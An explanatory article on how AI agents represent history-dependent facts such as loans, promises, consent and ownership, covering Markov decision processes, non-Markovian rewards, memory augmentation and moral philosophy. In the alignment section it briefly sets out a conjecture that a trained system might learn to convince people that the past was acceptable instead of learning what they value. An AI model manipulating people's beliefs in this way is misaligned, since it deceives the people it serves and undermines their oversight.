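# History-dependent facts in an AI agent's model of the world

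## States, histories and the Markov property

A history-dependent fact is a fact about the present that holds because of something that happened earlier. A person who borrowed money last month owes it today, and a guest may enter a house tonight because the owner said so this morning. The debt and the permission may not be visible in the physical state of the world, so people keep track of them by remembering them and writing them down. An artificial agent is a program or robot that chooses actions to pursue an objective. It must store such facts in its world model, the part of the agent that represents its situation and predicts the results of its actions. If the world model covers only the present arrangement of objects, the agent may be unable to tell a gift from a loan, or a guest from a trespasser.

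A household robot has instructions to clear the garden shed and sell whatever the household can spare. On Wednesday, a buyer offers a good price for a ladder in the shed. The ladder came from the neighbour in one of three ways: he gave it to the household on Monday, he lent it on Monday until Friday, or someone in the household took it from his garden without asking. The shed looks the same in all three cases. On the ordinary moral understanding of gifts and loans, the robot may sell the ladder if it was a gift, but should not if it was lent or taken.

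### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical rewards, has standard terms for problems of this kind. At each time step, the agent is in a state and chooses an action. The *state* is the description of the present situation in the agent's model, and it may leave out much of the world's physical condition. The agent then moves to a next state and receives a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened. A transition function gives the probability of each such move, or *transition*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The *history* is the sequence of states, actions and events so far.

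A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function, where transitions and rewards depend only on the present state and action. The agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is its battery level, which is either high or low. If the robot searches for cans on a high battery, the battery stays high with probability α and drops to low with probability 1 − α. If it searches on a low battery, the battery stays low with probability β. Otherwise the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3, compared with +1 for each can. The robot can also wait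 for people to bring it cans, or recharge when the battery is low. None of these numbers depends on how the battery came to be low.

Every MDP has an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each state, as Gaon and Brafman (2020) recall in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*. An agent in an MDP can therefore ignore its history and still act optimally, but it may do much worse if it ignores its history in a problem that only resembles an MDP.

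### Two conditions under one name

The condition that makes it safe to discard the past is the Markov property: once the present state and action are known, the earlier history makes no difference. There are two things to which it might have made a difference, and so there are two conditions. The first concerns transitions:

Pr(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) = Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. The chance of each next state is the same whether one conditions on the whole history or on its last step alone. The second condition concerns rewards:

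R(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) = R(sₜ, aₜ)

Any two histories that end in the same state and action earn the same reward at that step. Sutton and Barto's chapter combines both conditions into a single probability for the next state and reward, which is convenient but makes it harder to see that one condition can hold when the other fails. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, write the conditions separately and point out that a process can violate either or both.

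Gaon and Brafman's leading example breaks only the second. A robot earns a reward for bringing coffee if someone asked for coffee earlier and has not yet received it. The state records only the requests and deliveries of the current moment. Three short histories show the difficulty:

| History | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Reward at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | request | nothing | delivery | 1 |
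| B | nothing | nothing | delivery | 0 |
| C | request | delivery | delivery | 0 |

In all three histories, nobody is making a request at step 3 and the robot delivers a cup, but only in A is there an open order for the cup to fill. The transitions can still be Markovian. If requests arrive at random, the past doesn't help predict the next one. Gaon and Brafman add a second case of the same form, in which serving food earns a reward only if the cook washed their hands earlier and has done nothing since to dirty them.

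Gaon and Brafman note that an agent that learns in such a setting without tracking the order may learn always to make coffee or never to make it, depending on how often people ask and how much effort a cup takes. As an invented example, suppose that someone asks for coffee on three mornings out of ten, and that the robot decides whether to make it each afternoon, when the request no longer shows. A wanted cup earns a reward of 1, and making any cup carries a penalty of 0.2. Always making coffee then earns an average of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 a day and never making it earns nothing, so the agent makes coffee every day. If the penalty is 0.4, always making coffee averages −0.1 a day, so the agent never makes it. A robot that remembered the morning would do better in both cases, averaging 0.24 a day in the first and 0.18 in the second.

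A toy problem from *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) can illustrate the opposite failure. It is a maze with two actions, wait and run. Each time the agent waits, it sees "left" or "right" with equal probability. When it runs, it sees whichever side came up first, no matter how many times it has waited since. If the state is the latest observation, an agent that saw left and then right is in the same state as one that saw right twice. But if both now run, the first is certain to see left and the second is certain to see right, so the transitions depend on history. If we add a reward of −1 for each run and 0 for each wait, the reward depends only on the current action, so the second condition holds while the first fails.

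Researchers disagree about whether non-Markovian rewards or non-Markovian transitions deserve more attention. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), which used an earlier version of the coffee example, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove observed that it is usually not difficult to find a state in which a robot's actions have Markovian effects, but that it is harder to find natural Markovian rewards. *Learning non-Markovian Decision-Making from State-only Sequences* (2023) also assumes Markovian transitions, because one can usually re-describe the states until the transitions become Markovian. Wang and Li, however, treat transitions as the more essential matter in *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* (2025).

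The ladder example involves both prediction and reward. The ladder weighs the same whoever owns it, but the neighbour is likely to knock on Friday if he lent it and not if he gave it away, so an agent that knows only the current state of the shed will also predict badly. The reward problem can remain even when the prediction problem disappears. If the neighbour has forgotten the loan and will never knock, the two histories may lead to the same predictions, but selling the ladder is still wrong if it was a loan and acceptable if it was a gift.

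### A property of the description

Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property as "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state", and warn against calling worlds themselves Markovian or non-Markovian. A state has the property if it includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Without changing anything in the kitchen, we can add to the coffee robot's state a yes-or-no variable that a request sets to "yes" and a delivery sets to "no". At the start of step 3, the variable is "yes" in history A and "no" in B and C, and the reward now depends only on the state and the action.

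*Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) defines the Markov property relative to a state-representation function, φ, which maps the whole history to a state. The same environment may be Markov under one such function and not under another, and it may be Markov under many. One candidate is a function that keeps only the latest observation. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes a related distinction between the environment's own state, which is generally hidden from the agent, and the state that the agent constructs from its past observations, actions and rewards.

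Choosing φ to be the function that returns the history unchanged always works. Wang and Li use this to prove that decision processes with and without the Markov property are equivalent in a precise mathematical sense, since any process without the property becomes an MDP once the entire history counts as the state. This result is of limited practical use to an agent because the state then grows at every step and never repeats, so the agent cannot look up what worked the last time it was in the same position. The practical task is to add just enough memory for the purpose.

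Designers tend to start with too little information in the state. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, remark that planning problems often fail the Markov requirement when people encode them in the "obvious" way. For a shed, the obvious encoding is a list of the objects in it and where they stand.

### Unseen facts and historical facts

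An agent can also go wrong because it cannot see part of the current state. This is called partial observation, and it is easily confused with history-dependence. Suppose the ladder has a cracked rung on the side that faces the wall. The robot's camera does not show the crack, but the crack is there now, and the robot can find it by turning the ladder round. The usual model for partial observation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the underlying state has the Markov property but the agent receives only observations that depend on that state. The agent then works with probabilities for what the state might be.

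The loan is different because no feature of the shed's current state makes the ladder a borrowed one. This is true even if the robot learns that state completely by turning the ladder round, weighing it and photographing every board of the shed. Bacchus and colleagues set up their problem in the same way in 1996. Their agent always knows exactly which state it is in, but the reward still depends on the path.

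The confusion arises partly because memory helps in both cases, but for different reasons. With the cracked rung, an earlier glimpse of the ladder's other side is evidence about the ladder's present condition. With the coffee, the earlier request is part of what the reward is for. Gaon and Brafman point to a further difference. The coffee robot can't directly observe the variable it lacks, but that variable changes in a fixed way with events the robot witnesses, so a robot that has been present throughout can work out its value with certainty. In a POMDP, even an agent with perfect recall may have only probabilities.

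The distinction matters for experiments too. Wang and Li complain that many test problems for history-dependence are made by masking part of what the agent observes in an ordinary MDP. Masking may destroy information, which makes the problem harder for reasons unrelated to memory. They instead disguise each state by combining it with earlier ones, for instance by adding the vectors together, so that the original can always be recovered from the full history. Because no information is lost, an agent that fails on such a problem has failed to remember the history or to decode it.

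A robot in a real household may face both difficulties at once. If it was there on Monday and heard the neighbour say "until Friday", it only has to remember this. If it arrived on Tuesday, it never observed the loan being made and will have to look for evidence, such as a note or the neighbour's own account. A state that included the neighbour's brain would contain a trace of the loan, but that wouldn't make the loan itself a present fact. The trace is only evidence of the loan, since the household would still owe him a ladder if he forgot.

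### The two-histories test

A proposed state leaves out something that matters if two histories end in that state but the right action differs between them. A policy that reads only the state must treat both histories alike, so it cannot be right in both. Choosing at random does not solve the problem. If a robot sells a ladder with probability *p*, it makes a wrongful sale with probability *p* when the ladder is on loan and misses a proper sale with probability 1 − *p* when the ladder was a gift. At least one of these error probabilities is always a half or more.

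The test is narrower than the Markov property for rewards. If the household credits the robot on Wednesday for work it did on Monday, regardless of what it does on Wednesday, then Wednesday's reward depends on history. But the robot's choice of action does not, so a designer can leave this kind of dependence out of the state without making the robot's decisions worse.

The result also depends on the decision. The robot should refuse to sell the ladder whether the household borrowed it or stole it. But if someone wants to clean the gutters on Thursday, the household may use a borrowed ladder and should not use a stolen one. It should return a borrowed ladder by Friday and a stolen one immediately. A state with a single added feature, "ours" or "not ours", would therefore pass the test for selling the ladder but fail it for using and returning it.

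The test also has to extend both histories by the same later events and compare what is right then, not only what is right now. On Tuesday, before any buyer has called, leaving the ladder where it stands is right whether it was a gift or a loan. On Wednesday, the right action depends on which it was. Gaon and Brafman's learning agent makes a comparison of this form when it uses L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning finite-state machines. L* treats two histories as equivalent as long as no continuation on its list leads to a reward after one but not after the other.

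An agent's own records may never contain the comparison that the test needs. Murjani and Patel describe a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after every late delivery on it, suspecting that lateness carries over into the next period. Models with and without this carryover make the same predictions about every shipment the planner sends. Murjani and Patel prove that the odds between the two models therefore never change, however much data the planner collects. The planner could test the suspicion by breaking the rule once and sending a shipment along the route just after a late delivery.

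## What promises, debts, consent and ownership add to the physical state

Promises, debts, consent and ownership are history-dependent facts that each begin with one event and end with another. In between, they change what people may do, often without changing anything visible.

| Fact | What creates it | What ends it | What it does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Someone undertakes to do something for another person, who does not refuse | Performance, or release by the person who received the promise | The promisor must do it, and the other person may insist on it |
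| Debt | A loan, a purchase on credit, or damage to someone's property | Repayment, or the creditor's decision to forgive it | The debtor must pay or return what they owe, and the creditor may claim it |
| Consent | A person with the right to refuse something agrees to it | Withdrawal, expiry, or completion of the agreed act | Someone else may do what would otherwise be a wrong, such as entering a house |
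| Ownership | Someone acquires a thing that nobody owns, or receives it from its owner | Transfer to someone else, or abandonment | The owner may use, lend or sell the thing, and others need the owner's consent |

The loan of the ladder involves all four. The neighbour owns the ladder and consents to its use until Friday. The household promises to return it and owes it to him until they do. If he calls on Thursday to say they can keep it, and they accept, the promise, the debt and his ownership all end, although the ladder hasn't moved.

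### Duties that come from earlier acts

In *The Right and the Good*, W. D. Ross (1930) wrote that someone who keeps a promise out of duty thinks "much more of the past than of the future". He listed several duties that rest on previous acts. Promises create duties of fidelity, wrongs create duties of reparation, and services received create duties of gratitude. Ross was arguing against the theory that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. He objected that this theory recognises only one morally important relation between people, that one can benefit the other, when someone may also be one's creditor or a person to whom one has made a promise. For example, if two neighbours both need a borrowed ladder on Friday, the borrower has to consider which of them lent it.

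Ross called these duties *prima facie* duties, meaning that each counts in favour of an act but other duties can outweigh it. A person who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose may break the appointment to prevent a serious accident, but should make it up to the friend afterwards. An agent therefore shouldn't delete a promise from its state when something more urgent comes up. If the household breaks the borrowed ladder while rescuing a child from a fire, it has acted rightly but still owes the neighbour a ladder.

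An agent also has to store who made the promise and to whom. Ross wrote that promising puts the promisor in a new relation "to one person in particular", and normally only that person can release the promisor. H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), described that person as having temporary authority over what the promisor does. Stephen Darwall adds that the other person can refuse a promise, as they can a gift. If the household told the neighbour that it didn't want his ladder and he left it in the shed anyway, the ladder is still his. A robot that recorded only his offer and the ladder's arrival would wrongly conclude that the household owns it.

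Consent, by contrast, removes a restriction on someone else. David Owens, another philosopher discussed in the encyclopedia, treats consent and promising as related powers to change by declaration what people may or must do. The order of events matters. Suppose that on Monday the neighbour gives the robot permission to enter his garden, and on Tuesday he withdraws it. The robot did nothing wrong if it entered on Monday evening, but it trespassed if it entered on Wednesday. By Wednesday night, permission, entry and withdrawal have happened in both cases, so a list of these events without their order would not show whether the robot trespassed.

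### Facts that people create by saying so

David Hume found it mysterious that words could do this. He compared promising to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that a priest's words turn bread into the body of Christ, because in both cases words are supposed to change the nature of something. In the twentieth century, J. L. Austin and John Searle gave a less mysterious account. Austin pointed out that people can do some things, such as betting or promising, simply by uttering a sentence in the right conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle saw a promise as an institutional act that the rules of promising make possible. John Rawls had earlier compared such rules to those of baseball, without which hitting a ball over a fence would not be a home run.

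The physical event that creates a promise may be only a few seconds of sound, and even a recording of it may not show whether anyone made a promise. The words "I promise to return it by Friday" create an obligation in a conversation over the fence but not in a rehearsal of a play. Rawls's version of the rule of promising applies only "in the appropriate circumstances", and he required a promise to be voluntary and deliberate. To know whether a promise now exists, an agent has to know what people said and what they were doing when they said it.

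### How a holding came about

*Distributive Justice* (1974), by the political philosopher Robert Nozick, is the best-known statement of the historical view of ownership. Nozick argues that in a world without injustice, a person is entitled to a holding if, and only if, they acquired it justly when nobody held it or received it by a just transfer from someone entitled to it. Because actual people steal and defraud, he adds a principle for rectifying past injustice, but he does not work out its details.

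Nozick contrasts this with current time-slice principles, which judge a distribution only by who has what at the moment. He compares just transfers to valid inferences, since a just transfer from a just situation leads to another just situation, as a valid inference from true premises leads to a true conclusion. But while any conclusion that *could* be deduced from true premises is true, a holding that *could* have come about justly may still be unjust because, as Nozick puts it, "justice in holdings is historical; it depends upon what actually has happened." A thief's holdings are unjust even though his victims could have given him the same goods as presents.

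In an example from Nozick, a million basketball fans each choose to pay 25 cents to see Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends the season with $250,000. If we change the example so that he picks a million pockets for 25 cents each, the final distribution of money is the same, but he has to give the $250,000 back.

Storing past distributions would not solve the problem. Nozick notes that a principle can cover a whole sequence of distributions and still be unhistorical in his sense, if it depends only on how much each person had at each time. Nightly photographs of the garden and the shed would show the ladder in the garden on Sunday and in the shed on Monday, whether it was given, lent or stolen. They would not record what the neighbour said, or whether anyone asked him.

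Ownership can depend on events far in the past. If a household bought a ladder, the household's title depends on the seller's title, which depends on the title of whoever sold it to the seller. An agent can rely on a single entry for the present owner only if every earlier transfer was valid. Legal systems often limit how far back this goes by protecting some good-faith buyers or by barring claims after a certain number of years, but these rules also depend on past events.

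One can accept this historical view and still reject Nozick's politics, including his claim that taxing earnings from labour is on a par with forced labour. Nozick points out that socialists who think workers are entitled to what they produce also appeal to history, and that nobody judges the treatment of prisoners without asking what they did. A theory can also be historical and still require an overall pattern of shares, which Nozick's rejects. Rewarding people by moral merit, for example, follows a pattern but depends on what they have done. Schmidtz (2012), in *Nozick*, observes that Nozick's categories are harder to separate than they first appear, and that not all patterned principles are time-slice principles.

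Historical facts can also matter in a theory that tells agents to bring about the best outcome. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen argued that preferences may depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host puts them in the most comfortable chair but unwilling to take it unprompted. Sen calls the end result alone the culmination outcome, and the end result together with the process that led to it the comprehensive outcome. An agent that ranks comprehensive outcomes can maximise in the ordinary way and still prefer a ladder received as a gift to the same ladder stolen. Sen also notes that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. The robot in the shed has to answer the buyer on Wednesday even if it has not worked out whose ladder it is.

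### If physics preserves the past

One objection comes from physics. If the laws of nature are deterministic and reversible, a complete description of the world at one moment fixes everything that happened before it and everything that will happen after. The neighbour's words on Monday would have left effects in the motion of the air, the warmth of the walls and the cells of his brain, so the complete present state of the world would fix whether the ladder is on loan.

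Even if this is right, it does not help the robot. Let *F* be the law that takes the complete state of the world at one moment to its state at the next. *F* is reversible if it never takes two different states to the same one. But the robot works only with a summary, such as a list of the objects in the shed, and two complete states can have the same summary even if *F* takes them to different next states. The robot then cannot work out from the list alone which of the two is the real one.

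A more detailed summary would still be far from enough to reconstruct Monday's events. Any light that bounced off the neighbour on Monday and escaped into a clear sky is about 50 billion kilometres away by Wednesday, so even a perfect scan of the Earth would miss part of the state. Small measurement errors would also grow as the robot ran the laws of physics backwards. If each hour multiplied an error by ten, reconstructing events from 48 hours ago would require measurements 10⁴⁸ times as precise as the answer.

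Even if a being could do the calculation in the objection, it would infer the loan from the present state and the debt from the loan. It would still need the idea of a loan and would still be using the past to settle what the household owes.

### Memories and documents

People know what they agreed on Monday because they remember it, write it down and ask each other, not because they reconstruct it from the motion of air molecules. Memories and documents exist in the present, and for most debts and sales they contain, in practice, nearly everything about the past that matters. This is why banks and land registries work.

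Some promises leave no record except in one person's memory. If a woman, alone with her dying brother, promises to look after his dog, and he dies that night, only she remembers the promise. Ross used a similar case, in which two men are dying alone together and one has made the other a promise. He thought it obvious that the duty to keep it does not disappear just because nobody else will ever be affected.

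If an illness then destroys the woman's memory of the promise, no usable evidence of it is left. On Ross's view she presumably still has the duty, because it rests on the promise, not on her memory of it. She would not be to blame for failing to carry it out, since Ross separates which act is right from whether someone deserves blame for not doing it. Not everyone will accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists promises to the dead among the hard cases for current theories, partly because philosophers disagree about whether anyone can harm the dead.

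A thought experiment by Bertrand Russell separates records from the past more completely. He pointed out that the world could, without logical contradiction, have come into existence five minutes ago, complete with people who "remember" a past that never happened. Two worlds could therefore be identical now but have different pasts. In both, Anna has an IOU for 100 euros in her drawer, and she and Ben remember the loan. In the first world, he lent her the money last month. The second world is five minutes old, so the IOU is evidence of a loan that never happened. This case also bears on the objection from physics, because someone who ran the laws backwards from the second world's present state would still arrive at that loan.

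Russell's case shows that a debt differs from the record of it, but it does not help anyone decide how to act. Anna has the same evidence in both worlds, so in both she should conclude that the IOU came from a loan. The distinction becomes useful when records are forged or incomplete, because an agent that treats the record as the debt has no reason to look for further evidence. Some readers may feel that Anna should pay Ben even in the five-minute world, because he is counting on the money. They may think that people's current expectations are what matters about a loan.

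### Expectations and practices

In the simplest form of this idea, only consequences matter. Ross imagined a case in which keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good, breaking it to help B would produce 1,001, and all other consequences are equal. He thought few people would say the promisor ought to help B, though a much larger difference might justify breaking the promise. Utilitarians reply that the other consequences are never equal, because keeping the promise strengthens general trust by some amount *x* and breaking it weakens trust by *y*. They therefore compare 1,000 + *x* with 1,001 − *y*.

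Ross answered by raising the benefit to B to 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*, where *z* is a small amount. If *x* is 20, *y* is 30 and *z* is 1, keeping the promise is worth 1,020 and breaking it is worth 1,051 − 30 = 1,021. Under the theory, one should now break the promise for a gain of one unit, even after fully counting the damage to trust. Ross did not believe that so small a gain could release anyone from a promise.

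T. M. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, summarises two theories that are more careful and don't depend on adding up benefits. Many philosophers derive the duty to keep a promise from a duty to follow the rules of a social practice, while others think breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints.

Rawls held the practice view, on which breaking a promise is a kind of free-riding if the practice of promising is just and the promisor has voluntarily accepted its benefits. Seana Shiffrin, who rejects the view, describes it as deriving the moral force of promises from some other duty about the proper use of a convention. Scanlon objected that a broken promise primarily wrongs the promisee, not everyone who relies on the practice. *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* (2014) defends a revised version of the practice view, cooperative conventionalism, against Shiffrin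 and other critics.

Scanlon also argued that the wrong can occur where no practice exists. In one of his cases, discussed on Pomona College's course page *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), two strangers stand on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's weapon. One gets his spear back by leading the other to expect his boomerang in return, then walks away without returning it. He has wronged the stranger even though he made no promise and broke no shared convention.

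Scanlon's own account, Principle F, applies when one person, A, intentionally leads another, B, to expect that A will do something unless B agrees otherwise. It also requires that A knows B wants this assurance, acts in order to give it, and has good reason to think that it has worked. Both must know all this about each other. When these conditions are met, A is obliged to do the thing unless B consents to A's not doing it or there is a special justification.

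Critics have called this account circular. The neighbour expects the ladder back because he thinks the household is obliged to return it, but on Scanlon's account the obligation exists only because he expects the ladder back. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace made this objection and proposed a hybrid account in which the practice of promising explains the initial obligation. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against the charge but argues that the theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises. One difficult case is a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one.

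Liberman (2020) calls a case "marginal" for a theory if the theory struggles to explain why the promise in it has any moral force. The practice view has marginal cases too. For example, versions that base the duty to keep a promise on self-interest struggle with a con man who is only passing through a town, because he has no reputation there to protect.

Whichever theory is correct, whether a promise binds still depends on history. For Rawls, it depends on whether the person said the words and accepted the benefits of the practice, and for Scanlon, on who created the expectation and how. Suppose one neighbour expects a ladder on Friday because the household assured him of it, while another expects one because he misheard a conversation in the street. Their expectations are now the same, but only the first neighbour has a claim under Principle F.

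History could be left out altogether only if nothing mattered except what people expect now, however they came to expect it. The problem would then be one of partial observation, since a robot could in principle learn everything relevant by asking the neighbour what he expects, as well as checking the shed. But few people would accept that the household could then turn the loan into a gift by convincing the neighbour, falsely, that he had given the ladder away.

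### How far values depend on the path

The same problem has come up in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people want, where the question is how far human values in general depend on the path by which the world reached its present state. The question starts from a causal model, a map of which variables influence which others. Some hidden variables affect what people can observe, as a cracked ladder rung does when someone steps on it. Others may affect nothing observable in the best available model of the world, yet people care about them.

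Let *x*ₜ be the physical state at time *t*, including any sounds people are making, and let *h*ₜ be a history-dependent variable, such as who rightfully owns the ladder. Ownership depends on *h*ₜ₋₁ as well as *x*ₜ, because the ladder belongs to whoever owned it a moment ago unless something has just transferred it. Working out *h*ₜ therefore requires the starting value and every physical state since, not just the current one. Personal identity may be another example. If a machine made a perfect copy of someone and destroyed the original, many people would want to know this before deciding whether the person in front of them was the same one.

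An AI system may have no use for history-dependent variables when it predicts what it will observe. Learning to convince people that the past was acceptable might then be easier than learning what they value about the past. This is a conjecture about how training might go wrong, and its proponents offered no experiment to support it.

A *causal abstraction* groups together different things that have similar effects. "Human" covers many genetic patterns that lead to much the same kind of body, and a model that uses the word can predict well without listing them. A *protocol abstraction* instead adds a new variable that changes according to rules people have made up, mainly to coordinate with each other. Debts are the clearest example. Personal identity has elements of both, because a person behaves in fairly consistent ways over a lifetime, but people also follow rules about who counts as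 the same person.

The line between the two is not sharp, because beliefs about debts affect what people do. The neighbour knocks on Friday because he believes the household has his ladder. But his belief is enough to predict the knock, whether or not it is true. A system trained only to predict may therefore learn what people believe about debts, or who the records list as an owner, without learning who owes or owns what.

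An agent's goals can take account of protocol abstractions, such as debts and promises, if they are defined over whole histories instead of present states, but this is far more general than necessary. If one of three things can happen each day, a 30-day month has about 200 trillion possible histories, and each could get a different score under such a goal. Tracking a simple debt requires much less, because the debt changes only when someone borrows, repays or forgives.

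## Rewards that depend on history, and how much memory they need

A goal that scores whole histories can be far more general than a debt requires, so it helps to know exactly how much of the past a given goal calls for. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove supplied the formal model for such goals in 1996, the decision process with non-Markovian rewards, or NMRDP. A *non-Markovian reward* is one that can differ between two histories ending in the same state. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, define the model as an MDP with one change, which is that the reward function takes the whole sequence of states:

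MDP: R(sₜ)  NMRDP: R(s₀, s₁, …, sₜ)

A policy may then depend on the whole sequence too. The reward function takes only states as input, so an event such as a remark must appear in the state when it happens. Monday's state can include the neighbour saying "until Friday", although Wednesday's state no longer does.

Many ordinary instructions call for rewards that depend on history. Thiébaux and colleagues describe a care robot that earns a reward for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, and another for visiting the rooms of a ward in a set order.

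### The ladder in numbers

Suppose selling the ladder earns a reward of 5, breaching a loan incurs a penalty of 10, and leaving the ladder in the shed earns nothing. Half of all such ladders are gifts and half are loans.

| Policy | Reward if a gift | Reward if a loan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sell | 5 | 5 − 10 = −5 | 0 |
| Always leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell only if it was a gift | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

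A robot that sees only the shed can choose either of the first two policies or mix them at random, and every mixture also averages 0. Only a robot that remembers Monday can use the third policy, so in this case the memory is worth 2.5 per ladder.

The value of memory depends on how often the robot would be wrong without it. If nine ladders in ten are gifts, a robot without memory does best by selling every ladder, which earns 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 on average. A robot that remembers earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The gain has shrunk to 0.5, but the robot without memory still sells a neighbour's property one time in ten. A designer who looks only at average reward may therefore see little reason to add memory where loans are rare.

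### Carrying the whole history

Wang and Li's result, that the entire history always works as a Markovian state, is easy to check for an NMRDP. Let the enlarged state hₜ be the sequence of physical states and actions up to step t. The reward is a function of hₜ by definition. The next enlarged state adds the new action and physical state to the end of hₜ, and its probability depends only on that action and the last physical state in hₜ. Rewards and transitions therefore depend only on the current enlarged state and action.

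Enlarging the state to include the history greatly increases the number of states. If each day the neighbour either hands something over or doesn't, there are 1,024 possible histories after ten days and more than a billion after thirty. A robot that lived through a different thirty-day history every month would need about 90 million years to see them all.

The usual remedy is *state augmentation*, which adds just enough memory to the state for the reward to depend only on the enlarged state. Bacchus and colleagues automated this for rewards written in a logic of the past, whose operators include "previously" and "since". In that logic, the ladder is on loan if there has been no return and no release since the neighbour lent it. A statement with "since" has a convenient property, because its truth today follows from its truth yesterday and today's events:

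on loan today = lent today, or (on loan yesterday, and neither returned nor released today)

One yes-or-no variable, updated once a day, therefore replaces the whole record of what the neighbour said and when. Adding this variable to the state gives an ordinary MDP, and an optimal policy for that MDP is also optimal for the original problem.

Some of this memory may be needed only to assign the reward. In a small example from Thiébaux and colleagues, the agent earns a reward only the first time a condition becomes true. Adding a bit that records whether the condition has been true before increases the number of states from two to four. While the condition is false, one action makes it true with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.5. The agent can take the second action every time without consulting the bit.

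### The smallest memory that works

There is an exact minimum. Take two histories, h and h′, that end in the same physical state. They are *equivalent* if

R(h followed by w) = R(h′ followed by w)

for every continuation w, meaning every sequence of later events that could actually happen, including no events at all. Two histories may share a memory state only if they are equivalent.

To see why, suppose that an agent has the same memory state after two histories that are not equivalent. Then some continuation earns different rewards depending on which history came before it. But the agent updates its memory using only the old memory and the new events, so after that continuation its memory and the physical state will be the same in both cases. A reward that depends only on the enlarged state would then need two different values for the same state.

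One enlarged state for each class of equivalent histories is also enough. If h and h′ are equivalent, they stay equivalent when the same event is added to both, because that event and whatever follows it together form a continuation of h and h′. The agent can therefore work out the new class from the old class and the event alone. This argument is the core of the Myhill–Nerode theorem in automata theory.

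Considering only what could actually happen can save a good deal of memory. In an example from Thiébaux and colleagues, a reward requires one condition to hold now and another to have held two steps earlier. Once the process reaches a state from which the first condition can never hold, the smallest equivalent MDP stops tracking the second.

With a single loan, the rewards in the table above separate histories into just two classes, "ours" and "on loan", while the ladder is in the shed. If the neighbour lent the ladder, took it back and lent it again, the history is still in the "on loan" class. If he lent it and later told the household to keep it, the history is in the "ours" class, as it would be for a gift. Theft adds a third class if the robot also earns rewards for using the ladder properly.

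Deadlines require more memory. If the state contains no calendar and a loan lasts 30 days, the robot must know how many days are left, which gives 31 classes including "no loan". Now suppose the neighbour may lend a different small item every day, each due back exactly 30 days later, and the robot earns a reward for returning each one on the right day. The robot must remember whether there was a loan on each of the last 30 days. If two records differ on any day, the rewards will differ when that day's item falls due. There are 2³⁰ such records, again more than a billion, but the number now stops growing and each record fits in 30 bits. Thiébaux and colleagues state the general result that a reward for something that held exactly *k* steps ago requires *k* extra bits.

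If the debt has no limit, the number of classes is infinite. Suppose that the household borrows one euro at a time and the robot earns a reward for truthfully announcing that the account is settled. The robot sees the same empty shed whether the household owes three euros or five, but after three one-euro repayments the announcement earns the reward only in the first case. The same reasoning separates any two different debts, so no finite memory is enough, though a machine with an unbounded counter can track the debt. A credit limit of 1,000 euros reduces the number of classes to 1,001, which fit in ten bits.

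### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

If a designer may not add memory, there are tasks that no reward function can express. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three ways of specifying a task when the states are fixed: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering that ranks some policies as better than others, and a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a given length. A reward function expresses the task if the totals it produces match the specification. For a set of acceptable policies, for example, every policy in the set could be required to earn the same total and every other policy to earn less. Abel and colleagues prove that each type of specification includes tasks that no Markov reward expresses.

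Their proof uses an environment with two states and two actions, in which the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. For example, a robot stops at the front door and then the back door every night, and can lock each door or leave it open. The household wants exactly one door locked, but doesn't mind which. The state records only where the robot is standing.

Locking the back door must earn more than leaving it open if the robot left the front door open, and less if it locked the front door. But the reward at the back door cannot depend on what happened at the front, so no reward can meet both conditions. The ladder example has the same structure, with what the neighbour said on Monday in place of what the robot did at the front door.

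Such tasks also turn up in random samples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these settings, no Markov reward could express some of the sets. But the result depends on what counts as a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any single policy with one fixed action per state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. A suitable Markov reward may not exist when it must also rank other policies correctly. They consider correct ranking the more useful standard, because an agent in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy and the reward has to guide it among worse ones.

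Adding memory to the state solves the problem in the doors example. If the state includes one bit for whether the front door is locked, the designer can give a reward of 1 at the back door for doing the opposite. Abel and colleagues set this option aside because they take the states as given, but they acknowledge that history-based rewards are worth studying.

Letting rewards depend on history doesn't fix every failure. In another of the paper's examples, two policies differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches. They produce identical histories, so they must receive the same reward even if it depends on the entire history.

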